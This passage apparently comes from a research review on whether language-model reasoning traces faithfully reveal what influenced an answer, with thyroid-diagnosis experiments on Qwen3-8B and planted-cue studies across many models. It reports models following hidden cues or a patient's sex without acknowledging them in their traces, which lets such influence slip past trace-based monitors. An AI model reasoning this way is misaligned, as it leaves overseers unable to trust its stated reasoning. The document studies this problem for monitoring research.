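So the traces mention the patient's sex at most a tenth as often as it influenced the diagnosis. Scores above 1 count as 1.

R is only a minimum for how often the model relied on the information. Suppose a model always gives the right diagnosis when it sees a certain laboratory result, and gives it half the time when it doesn't. R is then 50%, but the model may have relied on the result every time it saw it.

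A score of 1 is weak evidence that the traces are informative. A model that called every detail in the prompt important would always score 1, because the method can't show that a detail had no influence. A low score is more informative, but its interpretation still depends on what a trace ought to mention. Bürger and colleagues assume that a factor with a systematic effect is one of the key factors, and they admit that it might only change the answer when the model is nearly undecided. To make this less likely, they exclude cases where the factor changes the frequency of the answer by eight percentage points or less.

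Another condition limits the study to answers that needed a trace. The model must give the answer a probability below 1% when it has to respond immediately.

### An influence on thyroid diagnoses

Bürger and colleagues used this method on Qwen3-8B, which had to assign patients to one of ten thyroid conditions using 22 details, mostly laboratory results and yes-or-no facts. For the cases that looked promising, the team collected 2,000 traces with a detail in the prompt and 2,000 without it. They used half of the traces to select the cases with a large enough effect and the other half to calculate the score. Using the same traces for both would have favoured cases where the effect looked large by chance.

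Another model labelled the traces. It counted a detail only if the trace used it to support or reject a diagnosis, so repeating "61-year-old male" at the start wasn't enough.

Among correct diagnoses that needed a trace, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, and a line about a "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either detail. These percentages are averages over only the patients for whom the detail had a large enough effect, not the whole dataset. In a second medical task, with 48 possible conditions, the traces also mentioned age and sex much less often than these details influenced the diagnosis.

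The experiment compares prompts that state the patient's sex with prompts that don't, not men with women, so it doesn't show whether the model would diagnose a man and a woman with the same results differently. In the published examples, the line about thyroxine reads "The patient does not have a query about thyroxine use". Deleting it removes hardly any medical information, so the model may be reacting to the wording of the prompt more than to a clinical fact. Bürger and colleagues require an effect in more than five patients with the same condition, which rules out an effect specific to one prompt, but the sentence could have the same odd effect in every prompt that contains it.

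They also tested whether the two details could have affected the answer separately from the trace. For each detail, they took traces written without it and found the earliest point after which stopping the model no longer changed its answer. Then they put the detail back into the prompt, held the trace's text and hidden states fixed, and had the model answer at that point, which gave it one forward pass to use the detail. The effect was about 7% of the total effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine line. When they held only the text fixed and let the hidden states change, the figures were 8% and 22%.

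Most of the influence therefore seems to pass through the words of the trace, although they don't mention it. This puts the omissions at Level 2, where the model needs the trace to process the factor. The evidence comes from only 13 patients for one detail and 14 for the other, all with the same condition. A single detail may also have little effect on a model that has just written out the reasoning for an answer, so the test may underestimate what the model could do with that detail in one pass.

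### Why one trace can't settle the matter

Some of the published traces suggest how the patient's sex could change a diagnosis without appearing in the reasoning. In one case, a 61-year-old man has a high level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and his levels of the thyroid hormones T3 and T4 are 1.20 and 114. Given the full prompt, Qwen3-8B called both thyroid hormone levels normal and correctly diagnosed compensated hypothyroidism. Without his sex in the prompt, it called the same two levels low and diagnosed primary hypothyroidism.

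Bürger and colleagues point out that reference values may differ between men and women, so a model could use the patient's sex to judge a result without this appearing in the trace. They also suggest that sex might slightly bias many steps, or that the network might reason about it without writing the reasoning down.

But the model also called the two levels low, and made the same wrong diagnosis, when the researchers deleted the man's age instead. Both details may matter, or the model may sometimes call these levels low whatever the prompt includes. We can't tell which from one trace of each kind, because the model picks its tokens partly at random.

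Using the same random numbers in both runs doesn't solve this. Deleting a word slightly changes the probabilities of the next tokens, which may change an early word of the trace. The rest of the text can then differ too, even if the deleted word has nothing to do with the diagnosis. Two runs with different random numbers could also produce identical traces from the full prompt, but the deletion might change the diagnosis in only one of them. Calling a trace "influenced" whenever the diagnosis changed would then give two identical traces opposite labels.

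The measure therefore applies to a set of traces. In the worked example, the patient's sex influenced at least 40 of every 100 traces that led to the diagnosis, and only four mentioned it. At least 36 must have left out this influence, but the experiment can't identify which ones.

### Cues that a model has to work out

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested the argument by Emmons and colleagues on eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and four Gemini models. They used graduate-level science questions that each model could answer correctly at least half the time, and added a cue pointing to a wrong option. A simple cue gave the option's letter. A complex cue gave a calculation such as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder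 of 2 when divided by 4 and points to C.

All eleven models chose the wrong option more often with a simple cue than with no cue, and many of their traces didn't acknowledge the cue. Dhoot and colleagues measured how often a model followed the cue without acknowledging it, and subtracted how often it chose the same option with no cue. With simple cues, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex cues, the difference was close to zero for most models. The largest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, at 17 points, though the researchers gave it a different kind of complex cue. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex cues fairly often, but its traces nearly always showed the calculation.

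The trend Emmons and colleagues described therefore held for most of the models. It isn't clear why models follow complex cues less often. They may fail to work out the cues, or having to reason about a planted answer may make them less likely to rely on it.

Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much each model needed its trace to work out five kinds of complex cue, by comparing how often it got the cue's answer right with and without a trace. For multiplying large numbers, the gap was 44 to 56 percentage points for GPT-5.5 but at most 12 for Claude Opus 4.8, so the need for a trace depends on the model as well as the task. How much a model needed its trace did not predict how often it followed a cue without mentioning it. Even when a model could work out the cue without a trace, it usually wrote out the calculation. Models followed cues without mentioning them at most 30% of the time for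 any model and kind of cue, so there wasn't much variation to predict.

METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) similarly reports that when a model needed its trace to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used the clue.

The models needed their traces for different things in these experiments than in the thyroid experiment, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. With a complex cue, a model may need the trace to work out the cue itself, so the written calculation reveals the cue's influence. A patient's sex doesn't have to be worked out, and it can affect how the model interprets a hormone level without a separate calculation. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become reliable when a model must devote enough consecutive passes to a factor. Testing this directly would require a task in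 which researchers could vary the number of passes required and keep everything else the same.

The results also depend on what counts as mentioning a factor. Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo-3, an open model, at several stages of its training. At the last stage, 76% of the traces they classed as not acknowledging the cue still contained some of the planted information. Some traces included a "success rate" that appeared next to the planted answer, but attributed the result to the model's own calculation. A broader definition would have made these traces look much more complete.

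### How complete does a trace have to be?

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace alone does not explain an answer, partly because an explanation should disclose all the relevant causes. In their view, a transformer processes information along many paths at once, so a single line of reasoning can describe at most one. By this standard, Qwen3-8B's thyroid traces could produce the diagnosis without being faithful.

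The obvious reply is that no explanation lists every influence. A doctor explaining a diagnosis won't mention every textbook or earlier patient that shaped it, and probably couldn't. Even Barez and colleagues don't ask a trace to report every internal operation, and METR calls consistent faithfulness a very high bar, which most safety work might not need.

Some omissions make an explanation misleading. Suppose a manager rejects a woman for lack of experience but would have hired a man with the same record. She may lack experience, and the manager may have considered it, but the explanation leaves out what she would most want to know, that her sex affected the decision. Whether an omission matters depends on the question the explanation has to answer. A trace in a thyroid case may correctly show how the model got from "normal" hormone levels to its diagnosis but not explain why the diagnosis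 changes when the prompt leaves out the patient's sex.

Zaman and Srivastava tested whether a trace can carry an influence without mentioning it. Like Lewis-Lim and colleagues, they told models that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. They kept the cases where one of three small models switched to that option without acknowledging the professor in its trace. Then they removed the professor's opinion from the prompt and compared the trace written with the opinion to the one written without it. The first trace made the professor's option more probable for every model and set of questions.

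This shows that part of the influence went through the trace, which counts against the idea that these traces merely justified a decision already made. It doesn't show that the traces described the reasoning correctly, since almost any text supporting option B will make B more likely. Also, the model used to judge whether a trace acknowledged the hint identified only 31% of the traces that did, so some traces counted as omitting the hint may have mentioned the professor.

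Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, this happened nearly 90% of the time with 16 traces. They take this as a sign that the other traces were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But if each trace had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would do so 81% of the time, and that would not make the other traces any more informative. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the rate hardly rose with other kinds of hint, such as black squares marking an option. We would also see this if models almost never mentioned those hints.

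### Influences that aren't beliefs or goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, asks what we could learn about an AI system's attitudes, such as its beliefs, goals and probabilities. He proposes "thought logging", which would record a system's most relevant attitudes over time. Finding that the concept of war is active in a network isn't enough, because the system might believe a war has started or want to start one.

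A trace has an advantage here because it consists of whole sentences, which may express a goal or a probability. In the best case, it could serve as a log of the system's thoughts. But Chalmers warns that traces often misrepresent what happens inside a model and are probably "highly incomplete", with key attitudes missing. The method also works only for systems that reason with traces. A trace that another system produces on request plays no part in that system's reasoning, so there is even less reason to expect it to be accurate.

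Even a complete log of attitudes might leave out what shaped an answer. Chalmers notes that a system can be sycophantic without having a concept of sycophancy. Similarly, Qwen3-8B might read a hormone level differently when the prompt includes the word "male", without having any belief about how sex affects hormones. The log would then contain nothing about the patient's sex, even though the word "male" had changed the diagnosis.

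### Is an incomplete trace the computation at a coarser level?

A causal abstraction may leave out detail, so an incomplete trace can still be the computation at a coarser level. Whether it is depends on which interventions' results the omitted details affect.

Suppose the patient's sex affects whether a model writes that hormone levels are "normal" or "low", and the model then bases its diagnosis on that word. The trace doesn't mention sex. If we take the trace at face value, we get a causal model in which only the laboratory results matter. Its predictions for three changes are:

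| Change | Prediction if sex is left out | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Change "normal" to "low" in the trace | The diagnosis changes | The diagnosis changes |
| Delete the patient's sex, but keep the trace | No effect | No effect |
| Delete the patient's sex and let the model write a new trace | No effect | The original diagnosis falls from 50% to 30% of runs |

The trace is right about the first two and wrong about the third. It is the computation that leads from the word "normal" to the diagnosis, which is only part of the computation that leads from the prompt to the diagnosis.

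If sex also affected the answer directly, the second prediction would fail too, and even the last step of the trace would leave out a cause. Putting the patient's sex back late in the trace has a small effect for Qwen3-8B, which suggests that most of the influence of sex comes earlier. Researchers would have to make the first change in real thyroid traces to find out whether the diagnosis depends on the word "normal".

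Other omissions don't affect any of these predictions. The line 340 + 68 = 408 leaves out how the network adds, but as long as it adds correctly, we can still predict what happens when we change 340 to 350.

We could try to treat the patient's sex as a detail of this kind by saying that the model calls the hormone levels "normal" in a certain proportion of runs. That proportion could be right on average over a mixture of prompts, but it would be wrong once we chose whether to state the patient's sex. Someone checking the model for bias would need to make that choice, though a doctor who only wants to check that the diagnosis follows from the model's reading of the lab results might not.
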